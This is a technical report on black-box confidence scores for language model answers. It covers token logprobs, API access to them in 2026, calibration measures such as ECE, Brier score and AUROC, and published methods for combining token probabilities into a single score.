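# Black-box confidence scores for language models: token probabilities, P(True) and LLM judges of groundedness

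## What is a confidence score, and what can a caller of a language model see?

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a language model's output is to be right. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and people can't check every answer by hand when a system produces thousands a day. With a score, the operator can release the high-scoring answers and send the rest to a person. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) formalize this rule with a scorer that maps each response to a number from 0 to 1. The developer picks a threshold τ, and the system flags every response that scores below τ.

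A confidence score can come from the probabilities a model computes while it writes, from the model's own grade of its answer, or from a second model that acts as a judge. Some methods use sampling consistency, the agreement among several answers to the same question. Decision models, a kind of model new in 2026, write no text and return a probability for each of a fixed set of verdicts. A developer's options depend on what the provider lets a caller see.

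### From logits to tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 entries or more. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For a token i with logit z_i, the probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

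where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens can come next: "Canberra" with a logit of 3, "Sydney" with 1 and "Melbourne" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. At 0.5 they are 98%, 2% and 0.2%, and at 2 they are 63%, 23% and 14%. Raising the temperature reduces the most likely token's lead over the others but never changes the order of the tokens.

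The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Two common settings restrict the draw. Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig* reference defines top-k as limiting it to the k most probable tokens, and top-p as limiting it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. In the example, at temperature 1, the answer would be Sydney in about one run in nine.

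APIs, the interfaces through which programs call a model, report these probabilities as logprobs, which are their natural logarithms. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative logprobs. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a model must label a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" gets a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. Raising e to those powers gives probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. The remaining 1% or so belongs to other tokens.

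### Three levels of access

A caller with text-only access sends a prompt and receives text. A caller with logprob access also receives the logprob of each token in the answer, usually along with the logprobs of a few likely alternatives. A caller who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, can run the model on machines they control, read every logit and internal activation, and retrain it.

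The methods in the following sections need only text, or text and logprobs. This report calls both kinds "black-box" because a caller can get text and logprobs through an API without access to the weights. Usage varies across papers. Bouchard and Chauhan reserve "black-box" for methods that compare several sampled answers, and they class anything that uses token probabilities as "white-box". A logprob gives the probability of a token but not the reasons for it, so Dong's claim, in announcing logprobs in Google's API, that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box" is an overstatement. When comparing results across papers, it is safer to go by the inputs a method needs than by these labels.

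Bouchard and Chauhan point out that a score built on logprobs comes from a single response by simple arithmetic, so it adds no delay or cost. Comparing sampled answers means paying for every extra answer. The drawback they name is that many APIs withhold token probabilities, so the score can't be used with them.

### Which APIs return logprobs in late 2026

Access has narrowed with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship release of 3 September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor custom values of temperature and top-p, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the wider family, up to GPT-6.1, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove all logprob options from a request unless a setting called reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

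By implication, a caller can still get logprobs from Terra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but only with reasoning switched off. Those logprobs describe the answer that the model gives without reasoning, so a developer cannot simply use them to score the answer that the same model reaches after reasoning.

The change affected developers well before GPT-6. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one user said they had used logprobs to assess answers from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for a question and the model answers from them. The user had to drop the score after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Another participant replied that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered logprobs since o1-preview, the company's first.

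A model that returns logprobs may still fail when a request asks for alternative tokens. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tested several models with reasoning set to "none". GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token but failed with a server error when the request asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from GPT-5.4 mini. These are only a few tests on older models, but they are a good reason to send a trial request before designing a system around logprobs.

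Dong introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned logprobs until the API began rejecting the requests with an error stating that the model did not support them. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told that the API was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A forum reply is less authoritative than documentation, but this one agrees with the error message that other users received.

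The general API reference pages don't reliably show which models return logprobs. Google Cloud still lists the logprob fields, and OpenAI still lists an option to include logprobs with the model's messages, because these pages describe a request format shared by many models, even though some of those models don't provide them. Google's newer Interactions API has no logprob fields at all, according to the user report *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

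Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets code written for OpenAI's library call its Claude models. The Chinese edition of the layer's documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the logprobs field in the layer's responses as always empty. This does not show what Anthropic's native API returns.

Providers are also removing callers' control over the sampling settings. Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onward, and warns that future generations will return an error if a request includes them. Gemini 3.6 Flash uses a default temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 64, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to different providers, documents a similar refusal for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A caller can no longer adjust the randomness of Gemini 3.6 Flash, but can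 still ask it the same question ten times and compare the answers, since a temperature of 1.0 leaves plenty of randomness.

When a caller does get logprobs, they cover only the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's archived guide *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a limit of five alternatives per token. The current limit is 20, according to the source code of AI SDK, a programming library that cites OpenAI's reference, and Dong gives the same limit for Gemini. For a token outside the list, the caller knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest listed value. In the restaurant example, with three labels on the list, any unlisted token has a probability of at most 0.4%. This bound is often enough, but a caller can only approximate quantities that depend on the whole distribution, such as entropy (a measure of how widely the probability spreads over possible tokens).

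### What a score can be about

This section has so far used "right" to mean several different things. Suppose a RAG system receives the question "When did Ada Lovelace die? Reply with the year only." The software retrieves a biographical article with a typo that gives the year of her death as 1825 instead of 1852. The model replies, "Ada Lovelace died in 1825."

The reply is false but fully grounded. Groundedness, which many papers call faithfulness, is the degree to which the supplied source text supports an answer's claims, and this source supports the claim word for word. Context relevance is the degree to which the fetched text bears on the question. It is also high here, and a grader could establish that without seeing the reply. Instruction fidelity is the degree to which an output meets the explicit requirements of its prompt. It is poor here because the user asked for only the year.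 If the model had ignored the article and written "1852" from its training, the reply would have been true and in the requested format, but ungrounded.

A checker needs knowledge from outside the article to catch the error, because nothing in the article contradicts the reply. A grounded answer can therefore be false when its source is wrong, but groundedness is still worth measuring. A company that answers questions from its own refund policy wants the policy as written, and grounded answers are true most of the time if the source is well kept.

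Authors do not always say which property their score measures. Bouchard and Chauhan define a hallucination as any nonfactual content, so their scores are meant to measure truth. Dong proposes the average logprob of a RAG answer as a "grounding" or "confidence" score, and reports that it was highest when retrieval had found the right text. The demonstration used a fictional knowledge base, where the source alone determines what is true, so it could not distinguish grounded answers from true ones.

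### Calibration and discrimination

A score of 0.99 may not mean that the answer is almost certainly right. In an example from an OpenAI guide, GPT-4o is given an article on Ada Lovelace and asked whether it contains enough information to answer a given question fully, True or False. For two questions that the article covers only in part, GPT-4o answered "False" to one with a probability of 99.14% and "True" to the other with 99.59%. OpenAI explains that the probability measures the model's certainty in its classification, not whether the classification is correct. To find out how well a score predicts correctness, someone has to compare it with correct labels on many answers.

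A confidence score can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the stated probability matches the observed frequency, so about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

Suppose a confidence score is 0.9 for five answers, four of which are right, and 0.5 for another five, two of which are right. Accuracy is 80% in the first group and 40% in the second, so the score is overconfident by 0.1 in both.

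Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy of group b − mean score of group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The example gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, and a perfect result would be 0.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the wrong one at 0.9 contributes 0.81, and the five answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.10 over ten answers, so the Brier score is 0.21.

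AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

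A constant score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for sorting answers. The model gets 60% of its answers right, so a score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold either passes all ten answers or flags all ten. The table compares this constant score with the original score and two variants of the original on the same ten answers.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
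|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one group, 0.5 for the other | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| The original scores halved, to 0.45 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| The original scores corrected to 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Halving the scores ruins their calibration but preserves their order, so AUROC doesn't change. A developer who wants to review the lowest-scoring tenth of answers could use the halved scores just as well, but one who reads 0.45 as "probably wrong" would throw away a group of answers that is right four times in five. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. Correcting the original scores' calibration lowers it from 0.21 to 0.20, while the constant score, which is calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones, does worse at 0.24.

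ECE needs the most caution of the three because it depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. For example, a score could give 0.5 to each of the six right answers and 0.75 to each of the four wrong ones. Its mean is 0.6, the same as the accuracy, so an evaluator who puts all ten answers into one group will compute an ECE of 0. With a separate group for each score, the ECE is 0.6. The AUROC is 0, the worst possible value, with either grouping. A paper that reports only a low ECE has therefore not shown that its score separates right answers from wrong ones.

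The meaning of all three measures also depends on what the labels record. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated against groundedness, so that 95% of the answers scoring 0.95 match their sources. If one source in ten is wrong on the point at issue, these errors are spread randomly across the answers, and every ungrounded answer is false, then only about 86% of the answers scoring 0.95 are true.

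## How are token probabilities combined into one score for an answer?

An API that supports logprobs returns one for every token, but a developer who has to accept or reject an answer needs one score for the whole answer. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the six tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.55. The answer is wrong because of "Sydney", the only token with a probability well below 1. At that position, suppose "Canberra" has a probability of 0.40 and "located" (as in "located in the southeast") has 0.05. At each earlier position, a single alternative token has all the remaining probability.

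### Products and averages

The sequence probability is the probability that the model would produce exactly this text. Each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account, so the sequence probability is simply their product:

P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_L

where L is the number of tokens. For the Sydney answer it is 0.51. In practice, software adds up the logprobs and raises e to the sum.

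The product of the token probabilities is the probability of one wording, and a true answer can have many wordings. The product also shrinks as the text gets longer. A 200-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.98 gets a score of 0.018. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports this problem in scoring the actions of AI agents. Harder tasks led to longer actions, whose products were consistently near zero, and the resulting estimates were "nearly useless". The probabilities came from a second, open model that read the agent's actions. This method can be used when the agent's API doesn't return logprobs, although the second model often could not see the agent's hidden reasoning.

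The usual remedy is length normalisation, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

G = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_L)^(1/L) = exp((1/L) Σ log p_i)

Papers commonly credit length normalization to Malinin and Gales (2020), whose *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* covers machine translation and speech recognition. They divided their uncertainty measures by length because long sequences can have higher entropy than short ones, which makes the totals hard to compare. The Sydney answer's geometric mean is 0.89.

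Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, 1/G, which is 1.12 here. Its minimum is 1, it rises with uncertainty, and it ranks answers in the reverse order of the geometric mean.

Some papers use the arithmetic mean, which is 0.91 here. It is less sensitive to a single low-probability token. If "Sydney" had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.55, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.82, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.46.

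Averaging creates its own length problem. Suppose the model had written "The capital of the country of Australia is the city of Sydney", with a probability of 0.98 for each of the six added words and still 0.55 for "Sydney". The claim is the same, but the product falls from 0.51 to 0.45 and the geometric mean rises from 0.89 to 0.94. A one-word reply, "Sydney", would score 0.55 on both. Padding an answer with predictable words can therefore raise its average.

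### The least certain token and its rivals

The minimum token probability, min p_i, is 0.55 for all three versions of the answer. The rationale for this score, given in *Functional Entropy* (2026), is that one low-confidence token may be a sign that the whole output is unreliable. But a long answer has more chances to include an unlikely token for harmless reasons, such as an unusual word choice.

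Two other scores also use the alternatives at each position. The top-two margin is the average gap between the most likely token and the runner-up:

M = (1/L) Σ (p_i,1 − p_i,2)

At "Sydney" the gap is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, and the average gap over the answer is 0.83. The gap is smaller when one other token has most of the remaining probability than when many tokens share it.

Entropy measures that spread directly. Over the top K tokens at position i, it is

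H_i = −Σ_k p_i,k log p_i,k

with k running from 1 to K. It is 0 when one token has all the probability. At "Sydney" it is 0.85, and the mean over the answer is 0.21. A developer can use either the mean or the maximum.

| Score | "Sydney" alone | Six-word answer | Twelve-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Perplexity | 1.82 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
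| Arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Minimum probability | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mean top-two margin | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Mean entropy | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) converts entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1 using 1 − H_i / log K. The score depends heavily on K. The "Sydney" token scores 0.23 with K = 3 and 0.72 with K = 20 from the same model probabilities, so a threshold set with one value of K can't be used with another.

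Chauhan and colleagues compared these scores on four models, with 1,000 questions from each short-answer dataset. The table gives AUROC for four combinations. BigMath contains maths problems, SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and DROP contains questions about a supplied passage.

| Score | GPT-4o-mini, BigMath | GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | GPT-4o, DROP | Gemini 2.5 Flash, BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
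| Product | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Minimum probability | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Mean top-two margin | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Mean entropy | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Entropy of the worst token | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

No score is best in every case. For GPT-4o-mini on BigMath, some scores rank the answers well and others barely rank them, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same problems the choice of score makes no difference. The averages did best on GPT-4o-mini's maths answers, and the lowest token probability did best on its factual ones.

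In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tracked the average token probability over the course of maths answers that include written reasoning. The averages for right and wrong responses were similar at first and then gradually diverged, with no single token accounting for the difference, which suggests why averaging can work for such answers. In all 15 combinations of five open models and three datasets, the arithmetic mean over the whole response had a lower ECE than the mean over the final answer's tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school problems, the ECEs were 0.053 and 0.166 respectively. Once the model has written its reasoning, the final number follows almost with certainty, even if the reasoning is wrong. The geometric mean over the whole response had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean in 11 of the 15 combinations, including all five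 on the hardest dataset.

The choice of score can change calibration while hardly affecting the ranking of answers. On OpenR1-Math, another maths dataset in Chauhan and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 89% of the time. The product of the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.58 and the geometric mean had an ECE of 0.04, but their AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.70. The geometric mean tends to be high, so it is well calibrated when the model is mostly right. For GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA, where only 8% of the answers were right, the geometric mean had an ECE of 0.45.

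### Weighting the tokens that carry the answer

In the Sydney answer, five of the six tokens mostly repeat the question. A natural fix is to give each token a weight w_i according to how much it matters:

C = p_1^w_1 × p_2^w_2 × … × p_L^w_L

Setting every weight to 1 gives the product, and setting every weight to 1/L gives the geometric mean. If "Sydney" gets a weight of 0.75 and each of the other tokens 0.05, the score is 0.64.

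*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) weights each token by how much the meaning changes when that token is removed. Its method, SAR, measures the change with a sentence-similarity model, then scales the weights to add up to 1. In the paper's tests on a conversational question-answering dataset, tokens with little relevance accounted for most of the total uncertainty.

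But SAR's token weighting did only slightly better than a plain sum of logprobs. Over four chat models and two datasets, with five sampled answers per question, token weighting had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.675 for the plain sum and 0.644 for the length-normalised version. SAR's larger gains came from a separate step that compares the sampled answers with one another.

Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, got a clearer benefit from a more cautious weighting:

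w_i = 1/(2L) + u_i/2

Half of the total weight is split evenly among the tokens, and the other half is split according to an importance score u_i, which sums to 1 over the answer. If u is 0.75 for "Sydney" and 0.05 for each other token, the answer's score is 0.75. To find u, the researchers masked one phrase at a time and used a model trained to grade answers to estimate how much each phrase mattered, given the question. They then trained a small 110-million-parameter model to predict the importance scores in one pass.

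Across three question-answering datasets and five models, MARS on average raised AUROC by 0.028 over the geometric mean, with gains from 0.004 to 0.058. On a set of 415 medical questions, whose answers often need several sentences, the gain was only 0.005.

Bakman and colleagues also tested where to put the weight within a phrase. If a model writes "Shakespeare" as "Shake" and "speare", the second token is almost certain once the first is there, so its probability is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. For Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, putting a phrase's weight on its most uncertain token gave an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.699 for the least uncertain token, which was slightly worse than using no importance weights.

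Selecting tokens can also improve a score because of how many tokens are selected, rather than because their probabilities are informative. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested UQAC, which multiplies the probabilities of the reasoning tokens most relevant to the final answer. Replacing every selected probability with the same constant generally improved calibration, even though the score then depended only on the number of tokens selected. UQAC's good calibration is therefore weak evidence that the selected probabilities are informative. SAR and MARS are less exposed to this problem because their weights add up to 1, so selecting more tokens doesn't by itself lower the score.

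Li and colleagues then built a score based solely on the number of positions where two models strongly disagree about the next token. Its average ECE across eight models and four maths benchmarks was 13.0%, compared with 39.3% for the geometric mean. If the model being scored is closed, the count can come from two open models run on its output.

### Separating doubt about facts from doubt about wording

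Even at an important token, a low probability may not reflect doubt about the facts. Suppose a model writes "She was a doctor" after giving "doctor" a probability of 0.4, "physician" 0.3, "mother" 0.2 and "lawyer" 0.1. "Physician" would make the same claim and "mother" a different one that could also be true, so only the 0.1 on "lawyer" suggests doubt about whether she was a doctor.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, built a score around this distinction, claim-conditioned probability (CCP). For each word, it is

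CCP = S / (S + C)

where S is the total probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, including the word itself, and C is the total for those that contradict it. Unrelated alternatives drop out. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails or contradicts another, does the sorting. "Doctor" gets 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.88. "Sydney" gets 0.55 / 0.95, or 0.58, because nearly all of the doubt there was about the fact.

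The method scores each claim in a long text separately, so a system can highlight the doubtful ones. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) justifies scoring claims on the grounds that a whole response is often too coarse to judge as right or wrong and a single token is too small to carry a meaning. Fadeeva and colleagues used GPT-4 to split the text into claims, gave function words such as "of" a CCP of 1, and multiplied the values within each claim. Multiplying worked slightly better than taking the minimum or an average.

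The researchers tested CCP on biographies of famous people, using an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia to label the claims. For Mistral 7B, CCP had an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.59 for the product, 0.58 for perplexity and 0.60 for maximum entropy. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it had 0.58, against 0.54 for the product. They suggest that the gain for GPT-3.5-turbo may be small because OpenAI then returned at most five alternatives per token. In a separate test, cutting the alternatives from ten to five lowered AUROC by 0.02, and using more than eight brought no further gain, so today's limit of 20 is ample. CCP looks like a real improvement, but even with an AUROC of 0.66 it only weakly separates true claims from false ones.

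### Reading one token

Other methods compute the score from only a small part of the answer. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) uses windows of tokens at the start or end of a response. For one of its scores, *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) uses a follow-up prompt to have the model pick the shortest part of its answer that best represents its certainty in the main claim.

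Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, go furthest and use only the first token of the answer's content, after skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". Their score is

φ = 1 − H / log K

where H is the entropy of the top 100 tokens at that position, rescaled to add up to 1, and K is 100. The idea is that a model commits to a name or a place with its first token, so any hesitation between answers should be visible there.

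The researchers put 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They told the models to answer in as few words as possible, without explanation. Each model answered once by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. For comparison, the researchers sampled ten more answers at temperature 0.7 and measured how many agreed with the first, either word for word or in meaning according to an NLI model. They also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers against the reference answers.

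| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token (φ) | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning, ten samples | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement word for word, ten samples | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The first-token score had the highest AUROC in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and was 0.002 behind in the sixth. Its lead over agreement in meaning was statistically significant in only three, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matched. The first-token score takes far less compute because it needs no NLI model and only one generated answer instead of eleven. Adding agreement in meaning to the first-token score raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that the two scores reflect much of the same uncertainty.

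Gabriel and Wang did not test sequence probability, so their results can't show that the first-token score beats its closest competitors, the product and the geometric mean of the token probabilities, on the same short answers. They also used 100 alternative tokens without trying other values, and commercial APIs return at most 20.

The method also depends on the format of the answer. φ is 0.82 for the one-word reply "Sydney" but 0.99 for "The capital of Australia is Sydney", because the rule selects "The". Ma and colleagues' results suggest a similar problem when the model reasons before answering, since the answer's tokens are then nearly certain whether the answer is right or wrong. Using a single token makes sense when the prompt forces the model to decide at that token.

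### Scoring a fixed label

If a classification prompt lists the permitted labels and asks for nothing else, a single token can determine the label, which leaves no probabilities to combine. In the restaurant example from the previous section, the 97.9% probability for "Neutral" is already the score.

Sometimes the same label appears more than once in the list of alternative tokens, and the probabilities of these variants should be added. In an example from OpenAI's guide, GPT-4o-mini sorts news headlines by topic. For a headline about a smartphone, the top two tokens are both "Technology", probably differing only in a space.

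A label can span more than one token. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), for example, the answers are numbers, and some models write "23" as "2" and then "3". The probability of 23 is then the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" after "2". The number 2 counts as an answer only if the text ends there, since "2" could also be the start of 20 or 23. A single response gives second-digit probabilities only for the first digit the model chose, so a caller can't calculate the probability of 31 from a response that began with "2". Labels that each begin with a different token avoid this problem.

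The same paper adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the top five tokens. If the total is below 0.90, the paper excludes the result from any analysis that needs the full distribution, because the missing probability could belong to any of the other answers.

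## When do token probabilities fail to show whether an answer is right?

A token probability measures how expected a piece of text is, given the text before it. Scores built on these probabilities can work because expected answers are often correct. They fail when a wrong answer has a high probability or a correct answer has a low one.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" correctly in 98% of its replies, but splits that probability among four phrasings: "Canberra" (0.30), "The capital of Australia is Canberra" (0.28), "It's Canberra" (0.22) and "That would be Canberra" (0.18). No single reply has a sequence probability above 0.30, even though the model is almost always right. Length normalization doesn't solve this, because the one-word reply still scores 0.30.

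A widely repeated falsehood can get a high score. Suppose 90% of the texts containing the words "The only man-made object visible from the Moon is" continue with "the Great Wall of China". A model that predicts text perfectly will give that continuation a probability of 0.9, even though the claim is false.

### Many wordings for one answer

Holtzman, West and colleagues named the first of these problems in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). Different strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed amount of probability, so a correct answer can get a lower probability than a wrong one with more common wording. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it ranks "Canada" higher if the first option is written as "U.S. of A."

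Their remedy for multiple-choice questions divides out how common the wording is:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic prompt)

The generic prompt is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose a question asks where to submerge oneself in water. "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic phrase, while "puddle" has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 100 for "whirlpool bath" and 10 for "puddle", so the method ranks "whirlpool bath" higher even though "puddle" is more probable after the question. With the largest GPT-3 model, the method raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions, OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another, ARC-Easy.

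Higher accuracy doesn't prove that competing wordings caused the errors. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to bound the effect. If the top option has a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, all other strings share 0.10. Even if all of them were synonyms of the runner-up, its total would be only 0.45, so competing wordings can't have changed the choice.

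Listing the answer options in the prompt moves most of the probability onto them. With two worked examples as well, competing wordings could have changed the choices of instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions) in at most 5% of cases on all three datasets. Accuracy did not always improve, and it fell substantially for some models without instruction tuning. Developers can therefore mostly ignore surface form competition when the model picks from a few listed labels. It remains a problem for free-form answers because nobody can list every correct wording.

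### Long answers

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, while averaging them makes a single error harder to detect in a long answer. Suppose an answer contains a wrong date, which is one token with a probability of 0.05, and every other token has a probability of 0.98. The geometric mean is 0.73 if the answer has 10 tokens and 0.95 if it has 100. Without the wrong date it would be 0.98, so the error lowers the long answer's score by only 0.03.

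*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured these length biases in translation, summarization and maths. On German-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty measured by the product of token probabilities rose with length, while perplexity and mean entropy fell. Translation quality barely depended on length, so both trends came from the scores.

Their correction fits a straight line that predicts uncertainty u from the number of tokens L, then keeps only the difference:

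u_corrected = u − (αL + β)

If u is the negative logarithm of the product, a typical token in the example above adds 0.02 to it, so the line predicts about 0.2 for 10 tokens and 2 for 100. The wrong date raises u to 3.2 for the short answer and 5.0 for the long one, which is 3.0 above the line in both cases. Subtracting the line's prediction here removes the penalty for length without diluting the error. In real text, harmless variation in word choice also accumulates over a long answer and can hide the error.

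Vashurin and colleagues measured the gains with the prediction-rejection ratio, which shows how quickly average quality rises as a system discards its least certain outputs. Random discarding scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 1. For Llama's Russian-to-English translations from a 2014 test set, the best score rose from 0.45 to 0.59 on one quality measure. Other language pairs gained less, and a few gained nothing. Averaged over the translation tests, the correction raised the ratio by 0.09 to 0.18 for the product, depending on the quality measure, and by 0.02 to 0.05 for perplexity.

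On grade-school maths problems, the correction added 0.09 for perplexity and nothing for the product. Longer maths answers were wrong more often, so the product's length penalty was partly justified. For tasks like this, the method needs some graded examples to estimate how much of the trend to keep. The researchers tested only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, and they warn that a straight line may not suit multi-step reasoning.

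### What post-training does to calibration

After a model learns to predict text, its developer applies post-training, which usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example answers with training on human preferences or other rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were less well calibrated after post-training than before.

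Token probabilities are less reliable for some models than for others. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when each model gave its exam answer a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the change on 22,267 trivia questions, using five open models with and without post-training. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities and counted the wrong answers that scored 0.95 or more. The table gives that count and the share of answers scoring 0.95 or more that were right, calculated from the paper's counts. Each cell shows the figure before and after post-training.

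| Model | Wrong answers scoring 0.95+ | Share right at 0.95+ | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that the number of confident errors grew to 10 to 35 times its earlier level after post-training. Reliability fell by less than that, because the number of confident right answers also grew, to about two to four times its earlier level. But about one in 30 answers that passed a threshold of 0.95 was wrong before post-training, compared with one in four afterwards for three of the models. The scores still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After post-training, 45% of Mistral 7B's right answers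 scored at least 0.95, compared with 11% of its wrong ones.

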